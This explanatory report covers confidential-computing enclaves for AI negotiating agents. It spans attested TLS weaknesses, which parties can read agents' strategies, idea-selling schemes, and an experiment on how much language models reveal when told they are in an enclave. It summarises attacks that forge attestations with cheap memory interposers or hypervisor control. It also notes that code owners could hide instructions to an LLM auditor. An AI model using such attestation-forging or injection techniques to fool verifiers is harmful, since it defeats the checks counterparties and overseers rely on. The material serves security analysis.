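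The formal proof uses a related argument. Suppose Alice, who has no secure processor, sends Bob a sealed bid that he mustn't be able to read yet. To show that a protocol is composable, cryptographers construct a *simulator*, an imaginary participant who has to work out Alice's bid from her messages alone. The simulator has no more power than Bob, so if it can read the bid, Bob can too, and the protocol has failed to keep the bid secret. If Alice has a secure processor, the protocol can require her to enter her bid into it first, where the simulator can read the bid but Bob can't.

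The extra setup for the shared mediator avoids this by adding a trusted authority, possibly the chip maker, which offers every party a secret identity key. Honest parties never ask for theirs. The server sends Bob a proof instead of a bare attestation. The proof shows that the server has either a valid attestation or Bob's identity key, without revealing which. Bob knows he never requested his key, so he is convinced that the server has a valid attestation. The proof wouldn't convince the journalist, because Bob could have requested the key and made the proof himself.

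How much this matters depends on what Alice and Bob want. Two companies in secret merger talks would worry a great deal about evidence that the talks took place, but many other users would welcome such evidence as a receipt. The impossibility result also doesn't mean that a shared mediator reveals Alice's strategy to Bob.

The duplicated program may lose its advantage on current hardware. The proof of that advantage depends on attestations being anonymous, as they were in Intel's original scheme. In December 2018 Intel introduced another scheme in which, according to Chen and Zhang, each machine has its own published certificate. Bob could then show the journalist an attestation from Alice's own chip, which his machine could not have produced. Pass and colleagues say that their two-enclave protocol would not be secure with attestations of this kind, while the single-enclave protocol needs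 only minor changes. Anonymity also makes location assurance harder, since Alice can hardly find out whose premises a machine is in if its attestations conceal which machine it is. Martinico and Kohlweiss, in *AGATE*, raise a more basic doubt about whether any real TEE can match the idealised enclave in these theorems.

### The right program on the wrong machine

The protocols of Pass and colleagues assume that the parties already have secure channels to one another. On the internet, such channels usually use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts most web traffic. A server normally proves its identity with a certificate. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation to the connection, so the client also learns what software the server is running.

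*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two such protocols, one from Intel and one proposed as an internet standard. Both replace the certificate with the attestation. The client then knows what software the server is running but not whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who has broken into one TEE anywhere could use it to impersonate the rest.

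With a shared mediator, Alice might connect to a different copy of it, on a machine whose host she never accepted. She would notice when she and Bob compared identifiers, but in the protocol of Pass and colleagues she has already sent her strategy by then, which is too late if someone has broken into that machine. Comparing identifiers before submitting anything would be safer.

A duplicated program is more vulnerable to impersonation because all its copies look the same. Alice's enclave could connect to a stranger's copy instead of Bob's and carry out her half of a deal that Bob knows nothing about.

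With separate programs, a measurement identifies the code of Bob's agent, but anyone who has that code can run it. Alice's agent might open her disk to a copy of Bob's agent that has no key to Bob's disk. Bob's agent should therefore have to prove both that it is running the right code and that it holds the key.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organisation a machine belongs to. Under its assumptions, diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that someone could physically attack. That makes sense for a customer who only wants their data kept private. But Alice wants to deal with Bob, so being diverted to a stranger's machine is a problem for her even if that machine is perfectly secure.

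The general remedy is to use certificates and attestations together. Sardar explained to the engineers who maintain TLS that an attacker then has to break into Bob's own machine, rather than any machine in the world. A draft from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, also recommends using attestation alongside ordinary authentication and tying it to an identifier for the machine.

The two proofs must also be about the same endpoint. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a valid certificate and a valid attestation are not enough if they come from different endpoints, and its design ties the attestation to the key of the current connection.

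*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a second flaw, separate from diversion. It affects all seven methods the paper examined for tying an attestation to a TLS connection while the connection is still being set up. If a short-term key leaks from the enclave, or if poor random numbers make it guessable, an attacker can get a client to accept an attestation from a different machine. The flaw has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that exposed the memory of web servers. Several vendors have acknowledged it. In September 2026 one of them, Privasys, switched two of its products to attestation after the connection is set up, while the draft still listed systems from Meta and Edgeless Systems as vulnerable.

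It is safer for Alice's agent to open the encrypted connection and check Bob's certificate first. The agent then asks for an attestation that covers a secret belonging to that connection, as in Imamura's protocol, and only then sends its first offer.

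## Who can learn the strategies that agents submit?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice has no reason to hide her strategy, because an agent that cooperates if the other side does is useful only if Bob can find out about it. But in a negotiation where Alice is selling something, if Bob learns the lowest price she would accept, he will offer only that. She needs Bob to know some things about her agent but not others, and each design keeps the secret part in a different place.

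### Where each strategy can be read

A program can't use an encrypted strategy without decrypting it, so at least one machine has to hold Alice's strategy in readable form. With a shared mediator, that machine belongs to the mediator's host, who could read both sides' strategies if the enclave's isolation failed.

The single-enclave protocol of Pass and colleagues also lets someone read strategies without breaking the hardware. The enclave outputs the key that protects Alice's messages to anyone who presents her identity key. Alice never requests her identity key, but the trusted authority can compute it, so the authority and the host together could read her strategy. A mediator for agents would have to either drop this function, along with the security proof that depends on it, or use an authority that both sides trust.

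If Alice and Bob each run a copy of the program, Alice's strategy is readable inside both machines, including Bob's. He can't see it while the isolation holds, but nobody has more to gain from breaking the isolation than he does, and if he owns the machine, he can spend as long as he likes trying.

With separate programs, Alice's strategy stays in her own enclave. Bob gets her agent's attestation and its offers, but he also needs to be convinced that her agent is worth dealing with.

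| | Where Alice's strategy is readable | Who could read it if the isolation failed | What Bob has to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared mediator** | The mediator's enclave | The mediator's host | The mediator's code |
| **Duplicated program** | Alice's enclave and Bob's | Both machines' hosts, possibly Bob himself | The agreed program |
| **Separate programs** | Alice's enclave | Alice's host | Enough of her agent's code to trust it |

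Agents built on language models can add a reader to any row. Jin and colleagues ran the agent's code in an enclave in their experiments, but called the language model through an outside company's service. If Alice's agent works this way, its prompts leave the enclave and the model company can read them. She can avoid this by running a model inside the enclave or using a model service that runs in one.

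### Public code with a private price

Suppose Alice is selling a data set and won't take less than 60 for it. She publishes her agent's bargaining program but loads the number 60 only after the hardware has measured the program. The measurement is the same whatever number she chooses, so Bob can check the program without learning her minimum.

Bob may still be able to work out Alice's minimum from the code. Suppose the program starts by asking for 100 and lowers its price by 5 each round until it reaches her minimum. Bob reads this, turns down every offer until the price stops falling, and buys at her minimum of 60. Alice would do better with a program that lets Bob make one offer, accepts it if it is at least her minimum, and otherwise ends the session. Bob then knows how the program will treat his offer but has to guess her minimum. Alice should publish only a program that would still serve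 her well if Bob had studied it.

Jin and colleagues built a system with this division. It first measures a public program containing the safety filter, then loads the developer's private agent as a secret input. The private agent must not be able to take control of the public program, for example by running commands inside the enclave, so they suggest allowing only prompts as private input. A single number would be much safer than a prompt, which could still be written to trick the filter.

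Bob may also want to know that Alice can't change the price during the session. Her enclave can include a hash of it in the attestation, but there are few enough plausible prices that Bob could hash them all and look for a match. The enclave should therefore hash the price together with a long random number.

The private part also can't include anything that Bob is relying on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he would learn nothing useful from a public program with a private setting for "cooperate" or "defect". *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Keeping a price private answers this objection for simple bargaining programs, but it doesn't help someone whose agent is valuable because of its code.

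### Asking questions about secret code

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that if all of the code is secret, an attestation can show that some program ran correctly, but not that the program has any property Bob cares about. A *zero-knowledge proof* can establish a property of code without revealing the code, but it doesn't show that the agent Bob is dealing with is running that code. The survey's alternative is to have a language model inspect the code inside an enclave and report only its judgement. Bob can rely on the judgement if it comes with a hash of the inspected code that matches the one in the agent's attestation.

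*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The owner of private code starts an auditor program in an enclave. The other party sends it questions, and the auditor reads files and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks every other output. Each answer has four possible values and so carries at most 2 bits of information, which means a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits.

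Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and an emulated enclave. Two of the five questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. When the auditor's questioner had the wrong paper, both answers were always "no". With the right paper they were usually "yes", and the exceptions looked justified when Rowstron checked them. The other three questions were about matters such as code quality, and 18 of the 63 answers to them changed between the two experiments, although the code was the same. An audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

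A dishonest owner could also hide instructions to the auditor in the code. Rowstron's system can't prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read, which could serve as evidence against the owner in court. The record won't help Alice much if she wanted trusted hardware because she couldn't take Bob to court.

The 80-bit limit protects a 256-bit encryption key but not a price. If Alice's minimum price is a whole number below one million, Bob can find it with 20 yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. To protect the price, the auditor would also have to refuse questions about it.

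Stephenson and colleagues raise two further problems with revealing properties one at a time. First, a buyer may not know what to ask. For example, an elephant might pass a forklift buyer's checks on lifting capacity and fuel consumption. Second, even a single answer can give away valuable information. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have helped rival programmes, even without any details.

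### What the outcome gives away

Even perfect hardware can't stop agents from using the result to infer what others submitted. Suppose a shared mediator takes Alice's minimum price and Bob's maximum, and sets the sale price halfway between them if a sale is possible. If Alice submits 60 and the mediator announces a price of 70, she can work out that Bob would have paid 80, and he can work out her minimum in the same way, even though the enclave kept both numbers secret.

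*Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) states that a secure protocol can't reduce what a participant can infer from their own input and the output. According to *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019), the same applies when a trusted third party or secure hardware does the computing. Changing the design therefore doesn't remove this leak, though agents may be able to reduce it by changing the rule they agree on.

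For example, the two sides could fix a price of 70 in advance and have the enclave announce only whether both accept it. If they do, Alice learns only that Bob's maximum is at least 70. However, a fixed price also prevents some good deals. If Bob's maximum were 65, both could gain from a sale at 62, but he would reject the price of 70.

Participants can also choose their inputs to learn more. Under the halfway rule, Alice could submit 0 to guarantee a sale. The price would then be 40, and she could double it to get Bob's maximum. If the enclave holds the data set and carries out the sale, she has to sell something she values at 60 for 40, but if it only announces a price, she can learn Bob's maximum without selling. An enclave that can carry out results therefore protects secrets as well as agreements, unless Alice can rerun the session without consequences.

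A common way to limit such leaks is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that no one person's data changes the result by much. *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions* (2020) points out that this is less useful when there are few participants or when the result is supposed to depend strongly on each input. Both are true of a sale between Alice and Bob, since there are only two participants and the price should depend strongly on what Bob is willing to pay.

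Separate programs usually reveal more than a mediator does, because they send each other offers. If Alice can read her agent's log, she sees the final price and every offer Bob's agent made. A mediator can keep the offers inside the enclave. Two separate agents can keep them equally private only if each is attested to hide its log from its own principal.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

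The NDAI scheme of Stephenson and colleagues is a shared mediator for cases where the secret is itself for sale. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified the underlying problem, that a buyer who has seen an idea no longer needs to pay for it. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate this with John Harrison, the clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea and then spent decades trying to collect his reward. They also cite a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups, which concluded that many never form relationships with investors because the founders fear imitation.

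In their model, an idea is worth between 0 and 1 if the buyer invests in it, and only the inventor knows its value. Without a deal, she keeps a fraction α of that value. If an idea is worth 0.5 and α is 0.4, she can earn 0.2 alone. If she reveals the idea without protection, the buyer pays nothing and gets the full 0.5. She therefore keeps the idea secret and earns 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 of possible value is lost.

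If both sides use the enclave, the inventor's agent reveals the idea there, the two agents bargain over how to divide its value, and the buyer's agent offers a price within its budget. The inventor's agent accepts only if the price matches the agreed division. A deal releases the idea and the payment together. If either agent leaves, or an agreed time limit passes, the enclave deletes the session.

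Because the agents split the gain equally, the inventor gets the 0.2 she could have earned anyway plus half of the remaining 0.3, so the price is 0.35 and the buyer keeps 0.15. In general, the inventor gets (1+α)/2 of the disclosed value, which is 70% here. A better fallback gives her a larger share. With α at 0.8, she would get 90% of the value and the buyer would have little to gain.

In this model, both sides do better than they would without the enclave, and it is in the inventor's interest to reveal the whole idea, provided the hardware is secure enough for an idea of that value. The buyer's agent must also be able to judge what the idea is worth, which the model assumes.

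The enclave can't delete what an agent has already sent to an outside model company. The buyer can also learn something from a failed deal. Suppose the buyer's agent has a budget of 0.35 and the inventor's agent won't accept less than 70% of the idea's value. If the talks fail and neither agent made a mistake, the buyer can infer that the idea is worth more than 0.5.

### When the agents make mistakes

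Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent whose offer misses the right price by a random amount and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The inventor's agent refuses an offer that is too low. If the offer is too high, the buyer overpays, but the budget limits by how much.

When the inventor's share is 0.6, the buyer's average gain falls to zero once errors can be as large as 0.4. If the budget is capped at 0.6, which is the right price for the most valuable possible idea, errors can reach 0.6 before the average gain falls to zero. The buyer can tolerate less error when the inventor's share is larger. For the share of 0.7 in the example above, the same model gives limits of 0.3 without a cap and about 0.36 with one.

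The paper concludes that budgets and refusals preserve most of the gains from trade. This is hard to reconcile with its model, in which half of all deals fail because the offer is too low. They fail however small the errors are, because the inventor's agent refuses any offer even slightly below its share. A sensible agent would probably accept 0.34 instead of 0.35 if the alternative were 0.2, so the losses may be smaller than the model implies. But a buyer who knew that the agent was flexible would have a reason to bid low.

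The buyer could instead add a little to every offer so that fewer fall short. In the paper's calculation, which assumes large errors, a small addition benefits the buyer only if the inventor's share is below one half. The share is (1+α)/2, which is always above one half, so the buyer is better off without the addition.

Mistakes by the inventor's agent do less damage in the model. The agent can't reveal more than it knows, and if it reveals too little, the inventor sells less of the idea but is still better off than with no deal. The model assumes that errors are no larger for complicated inventions than for simple ones, an assumption the paper acknowledges may be wrong.

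### Forgetting as a commitment

A buyer's agent can inspect an idea safely because it can forget what it saw. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study this ability in general. They imagine a pill that makes people permanently forget chosen facts, and that others can watch them take. An enclave attested to delete its memory comes close to such a pill.

In their version of Arrow's problem, the buyer pays into escrow, inspects the information and gets the money back only after forgetting the information. The buyer can also require the seller to forget it after a sale, so that nobody else can buy it. NDAI covers only the buyer's forgetting, because an inventor who sells an idea through an enclave still remembers it.

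Schlegel and Sun also show that forgetting can benefit whoever forgets. A shop sees the same customer on two days. The customer would pay the same amount each day, and the shop knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.3, then doubles the price for a customer who bought. Customers expect this, so only those who would pay at least 0.6 buy on the first day. The shop earns 0.45 per customer on average. A shop that forgets cannot tell who bought the day before, so it charges 0.5 on both days. Customers then gain nothing by holding off on the first day, and the shop earns 0.5 per customer on average.

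Forgetting can also weaken threats. In another example, a tourist offers $4,000 for a rug and the seller demands $10,000. Each holds out to look stubborn, and both lose time. If the tourist visibly keeps forgetting how long the bargaining has lasted, the seller gains nothing by holding out and accepts $4,000. They reach a deal sooner, though only the tourist benefits from the lower price. This outcome is only one possible equilibrium of the game, and Schlegel and Sun have not tested it on real agents.

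These arguments only work if the other side believes the memory has been deleted. With a shared mediator, deleting it once on one machine is enough. If the program is duplicated, Alice has to rely on Bob's machine to delete her strategy, and an old saved copy of the enclave could restore it.

### Do language models speak more freely in an enclave?

The NDAI model predicts that an inventor's agent will reveal everything inside an enclave and nothing outside one. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, published in March 2026, Bottazzi and Park tested whether language models behave this way. They gave ten models the role of the inventor's agent, with one of ten inventions to sell. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how much the reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

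There were four conditions. The prompt said either that the agent was not in an enclave or that it was. In the other two conditions, the prompt said that the agent was in an enclave and also told it to call a tool that checks the attestation. The tool reported success in one condition and failure in the other. Each combination ran five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. The average scores were as follows, with five of the ten models shown separately:

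| | Told "no enclave" | Told "enclave" | Attestation passed | Attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten models** | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

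Telling the agents that they were in an enclave, without evidence, raised the average amount they revealed by about half. A successful attestation added very little to that average, but its effect varied widely between models. Seven revealed more than when they had only been told about the enclave, and three revealed less. A failed attestation made all ten more cautious.

Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognise danger but can't reliably recognise safety. The results support a somewhat more favourable view of the models, because all ten revealed more when the attestation passed than when it failed. This is the cleanest comparison, since the prompts were identical. Comparisons with no attestation are less clean because the conditions with one also added the tool and an instruction to use it, which may have affected the agents whatever the tool reported.

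The bigger problem is that the scores are far from the prediction. If a score of 0.47 means that the agent reveals 47% of the idea's value, the inventor in the earlier example ends up with about 0.27 instead of 0.35. If her agent reveals 30% of the idea without an enclave to protect it, and the buyer takes that part without paying, she ends up with about 0.14 instead of 0.2.

No run took place in a real enclave, and the tool's reports were made up. Bottazzi and Park point out that in a real session nobody outside could read the replies to score them. Each run was a single reply instead of a negotiation. The prompt warned that real enclaves are not perfectly secure and asked the agent to weigh the deal against the risk of leaks, so holding something back was not necessarily a mistake. Newer models may behave differently. But in an earlier test with a similar result, language models playing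 the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI rules than when they negotiated normally.

If ordinary code, rather than the model, checks the attestation, it can withhold the secret from the agent when the check fails. The agent then can't reveal the secret in an unsafe place, although it may still share too little in a safe one.

### Do more machines make secrets less safe?

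*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. If several operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to notice that the results differ. But if each operator holds the secret, any one of them can leak it.

If Alice and Bob share a mediator whose host has a 5% chance of being compromised, there is a 5% chance that their strategies leak and a 5% chance that someone tampers with the outcome. If three hosts run copies of the mediator, each with the same independent 5% risk, and an outcome takes effect only when two copies agree, the chance of a leak rises to about 14%, while the chance that an attacker controls the outcome falls to about 0.7%. These figures hold only if the risks are independent. If all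 three machines use the same chip, one flaw could expose them all.

Noticing a disagreement is also easier than settling it. *VET Your Agent* (2025) says that a committee can ensure a computation's integrity by rerunning it if a majority of the members are honest. If there are only two copies and they disagree, there is no majority.

This matters for the duplicated program, which has exactly two copies. It has the full disadvantage in confidentiality, since the second operator is Bob, the person Alice wants to keep her strategy from. The gain in integrity is smaller than it looks, because if Bob has broken into his own enclave, he can make it report the correct result, so that the two copies agree, and still keep his disk locked. Comparing results checks the computation but not what each machine does afterwards. Alice's own copy does protect her against a false result, but so would a mediator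 on her own machine, if Bob would accept it.

The forum post proposes fixing this by splitting the secret between machines with *multi-party computation*, a cryptographic technique that lets them compute on it without any of them being able to read it alone. Adding operators then also strengthens confidentiality, but computation becomes slower and needs much more network traffic. Stephenson and colleagues likewise propose dividing an invention among several enclave providers, so that a few of them would have to conspire to read it.

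The argument doesn't apply to separate programs. The two enclaves run different code, so there are no results to compare, and neither holds the other's secret. If Bob breaks into his own enclave, he may be able to make his agent break an agreement, but he learns only his own strategy, not Alice's minimum price.

Pass and colleagues describe a more extreme case, *transparent enclaves*. The chip keeps its signing key safe, so attestations still prove what code ran, but everything else inside the enclave leaks to whoever runs the machine. A mediator's host could read both strategies, and with a duplicated program, Alice and Bob could read each other's. With separate programs on their own machines, each could read only what they wrote.

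## Who should host the enclaves?

If Bob can break into his own machine, he may be able to make it attest to code that it isn't running. Alice's agent will then cooperate with a program that defects. Since September 2025, researchers have forged attestations in several ways, once with parts that cost $159. Whether Bob could do the same depends largely on who has the machine.

### Four arrangements

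Each design can run on a principal's own machine or in a cloud. In the running example, the people who could physically tamper with the machines have very different reasons to do it:

| | Who has physical access | What they gain by breaking the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob hosts the mediator** | Bob | 5 instead of 3, Alice's strategy, and any keys or money the mediator holds for her |
| **A cloud hosts the mediator** | The cloud's staff | Nothing from the game itself, but both strategies and both sides' keys |
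| **Each side hosts its own enclave** | Alice and Bob, each to their own machine | 5 instead of 3, and the other side's strategy if the program is duplicated |
| **Each side rents an enclave** | The staff of one or two clouds | Nothing from the game itself, but whatever the rented enclaves hold |

Alice should be most reluctant to let Bob host the mediator, because a mediator that carries out results holds the key to her disk. If Bob breaks into it, he gets the key and can keep using it until she changes the lock. If her key stays in her own enclave, the worst he can do is trick her agent into opening the disk when it shouldn't. She might still accept Bob as host if he were a large company with more to lose from a scandal than he could gain from the deal.

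With separate programs, Alice's secrets are safest on a machine in her own office, but Bob has the least reason to trust that machine, because nobody would stop her from tampering with it. If she rents a machine from a cloud provider instead, Bob has more reason to believe the attestation, but she has to worry about the provider's staff.

A cloud provider has no disk of its own in the game, so it doesn't gain 2 by cheating, but it could still favor one side. Google sells a service for this arrangement, Confidential Space, in which several parties combine sensitive data in one enclave. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists matching companies' customer records for Google Ads as one use. Google runs the machines and also sells the advertising, so it isn't a neutral host in that case.

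Renting can also leave Bob with more control than Alice expects. *Mind the Gap*, a post by Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in TEEs, separates three roles: the operator who deploys the software inside the enclave, the manager of the host's software, and the owner of the hardware and the building. In an ordinary cloud rental, Bob is only the operator. If he rents a whole physical server (*bare metal*), he also manages the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines. He still can't touch the memory modules, but he can try any attack that works from the hypervisor.

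### Attacks on the memory modules

Server TEEs encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules. The WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, to watch or disturb the traffic between them.

Researchers disclosed the WireTap attack on 30 September 2025. It works on servers with DDR4 memory that use Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that isolates a single program. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the equipment cost less than $1,000, and the researchers needed under 45 minutes to extract a signing key. They used the key to forge attestations that passed Intel's standard verification. They then joined the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain designed to keep its users' data private, with one of these attestations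 and received the secret seed that the network's machines share.

A month later, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the attack to newer DDR5 memory and to TDX virtual machines. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine with every security update and the highest trust rating. The key let them sign an attestation for any code, on any computer, without running a TEE, so Bob would need to break only one machine once. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted a signing key that belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key.

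They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia processor in another computer as if it came from their own. Since many agents run their language models on Nvidia hardware, a dishonest host could claim that a model was running in protected hardware when it was not.

The weakness comes from a design choice to have these servers encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way every time, which lets an observer recognise when it recurs. The earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version handles up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update to existing processors can change the encryption.

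WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, but DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, alters it (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The interposer drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads the old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the hardware doesn't check that it is current.

DDRop works on servers with DDR5 memory that use the server version of SGX, Intel TDX, or SEV-SNP, which is AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines. On TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, so it passed attestation as the trusted program. They also read another virtual machine's private memory. Intel offers a stricter memory-protection mode that blocks tampering with other people's virtual machines, but it doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own. Forgery matters more to Alice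 because she is relying on a machine that Bob controls.

The attacker also needs control of the host's software and one short visit to install the board. The parts cost $159 per system in batches of ten, excluding labour and development, and the researchers have published the designs. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read its data.

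Intel and AMD say their TEEs don't protect against tampering with the memory bus. After TEE.fail, Intel did not assign the attack an official vulnerability number, and AMD planned no firmware update. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it. A buyer can't patch this kind of weakness, so it lasts as long as the hardware does.

Blockchain networks that had let anyone join with a valid attestation were the most exposed. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already had some control besides attestation over who could run a machine or added one.

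### Attacks that need only software

In November 2026, researchers disclosed two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall. Neither requires tampering with hardware, so keeping Bob away from the memory modules doesn't protect Alice against them. A cloud operator, someone who had broken into the cloud's systems, or Bob on a machine he owns could mount either attack.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that interferes with the processor while it sets up its memory protections, so that some of them are never in place. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, along with an add-on device such as a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers read and changed a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also gave a malicious virtual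 machine the measurement of a harmless one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless one. They tested a single chip from AMD's Zen 5 generation and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected.

*SKYFALL* describes an attack that needs only control of the hypervisor and reads data that a virtual machine leaves behind in the processor. The researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The attack doesn't forge attestations, but if Bob used it to read the private key that his agent signs messages with, he could write messages in the agent's name. Alice can reduce this risk by asking for a fresh attestation of each important message instead of relying on one key for the whole session.

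AMD treats these two attacks as flaws to fix. It lists updates for both, dated 12 August 2026, and planned to send server makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Once a fix is available, Alice can refuse attestations from machines with older firmware. She couldn't have done this before AMD knew about the flaw. Patches have not ended the problem so far, since Mior follows Fabricked, a software attack on the same part of AMD's chips. Tom's Hardware described Fabricked as needing neither physical access nor code inside the victim's virtual machine.

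Choosing Intel does not avoid software flaws either. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 security notices covering over 200 vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were not yet available (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*). The vendors also exclude some software attacks from their guarantees. Researchers showed that a malicious hypervisor could learn about a protected virtual machine through processor features that measure and divide up shared resources. AMD replied in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* that these techniques are out of scope.

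The five named attacks compare as follows:

| | Access needed | Equipment | Chips | Forged attestations | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WireTap** (September 2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Yes | Out of scope |
| **TEE.fail** (October 2025) | Physical, plus host software | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Yes, on Intel | Out of scope |
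| **DDRop** (September 2026) | One short visit, plus host software | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Yes, on TDX | Bus tampering is out of scope |
| **Mior** (November 2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | An add-on device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP, tested on Zen 5 | Yes | Fixes from August 2026 |
| **Skyfall** (November 2026) | Hypervisor | None | AMD SEV-SNP | No | Fixes from August 2026 |

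If a cloud provider hosts the enclave, its physical security keeps Bob from carrying out the first three attacks. For the last two, Alice has to trust whoever manages the host's software, at least until the fixes arrive.

### What a forged attestation is worth

Suppose Alice's agent receives an attestation for a program she has approved, and the attestation has probability q of being forged. If it is genuine, both agents cooperate and she gets 3. If it is forged, Bob's real program defects and she gets 0. By cooperating, she therefore gets 3(1 − q) on average. If her agent defects instead, she gets 1, because a genuine conditional cooperator would see that her program isn't the approved one and would defect too.

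Cooperating is better when 3(1 − q) is more than 1, which means q is below 2/3. She averages 2.7 at q = 10% and 1.5 at 50%. The limit is this high only because being cheated leaves her with 0, just 1 less than she gets by not cooperating. If opening her disk to a cheat left her with −10 instead, her average would be 3 − 13q, and she should cooperate only when q is below about 15%.

Bob chooses whether to forge, so Alice can't treat q as a fixed property of the hardware. A successful forgery gives him 5 instead of 3. If one unit of payoff is worth $100, he gains $200 per session and recovers the cost of $1,000 of equipment in five sessions. DDRop's parts cost $159, which he recovers in one session.

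These figures leave out the server, labour and skill, and they assume that he keeps finding partners. Alice will notice that his disk stayed shut, so he needs five victims who don't warn one another. Such victims are easier to find on an anonymous network than among companies that know each other. For a single deal, $1,000 of equipment is worth buying only if a unit is worth more than $500, while DDRop's parts are worth buying once a unit is worth about $80.

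If both sides host their own machines and forging takes no expense, effort or risk, each can choose between running the approved agent and forging its attestation. The payoffs are the same as in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with forging in place of defecting, so the hardware doesn't help. To deter Bob from forging, the equipment, effort or risk of being caught must reduce his payoff from it by more than 2 units per session.

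Hosting the enclave in a cloud makes an attack much harder, because Bob needs an accomplice who can get at the right server. If the chance that he has one is 1%, Alice averages 2.97 by cooperating. This protects her only if the machine really is in the cloud. She needs evidence of whose machine it is, because a forged attestation from Bob's basement can look exactly like a genuine one from a data centre.

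### Showing whose machine it is

The simplest form of location assurance is a list of machines, such as Google's registry of its own. Every attestation comes with a certificate, signed by Intel, that contains the processor's identifier, so anyone can look it up in the registry with one web request. Flashbots has built this lookup into its verification software. Google's tutorial pairs the lookup with a second check that ties the attestation to a particular virtual machine, which helps show that the machine is Bob's rather than another customer's.

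The lookup catches a forger who has extracted a key from a server at home. He can put any measurement in the attestation, but he can't change the identifier in Intel's certificate, and his server isn't on Google's list. The lookup wouldn't catch someone who had once extracted a key from a server inside Google's data centre, because that server is on the list.

The registry is recent. In the first half of 2026, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported that Google provided no such evidence for ordinary TDX machines, and that anyone could run Google's published start-up firmware at home and get an attestation that looked the same.

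Microsoft's Azure had signed evidence earlier. Each virtual machine there has a virtual *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a component that records what the machine loads as it starts and signs the record. Microsoft certifies the signing key, so the signature shows that the machine is in Azure. But the processor's own measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software underneath the customer's system. That layer manages the virtual TPM, which provides the measurements of Bob's agent. Microsoft has published source code for the layer, but outsiders can't confirm that it matches what is running. Alice therefore relies on Microsoft for both what code Bob is running and where he is running it.

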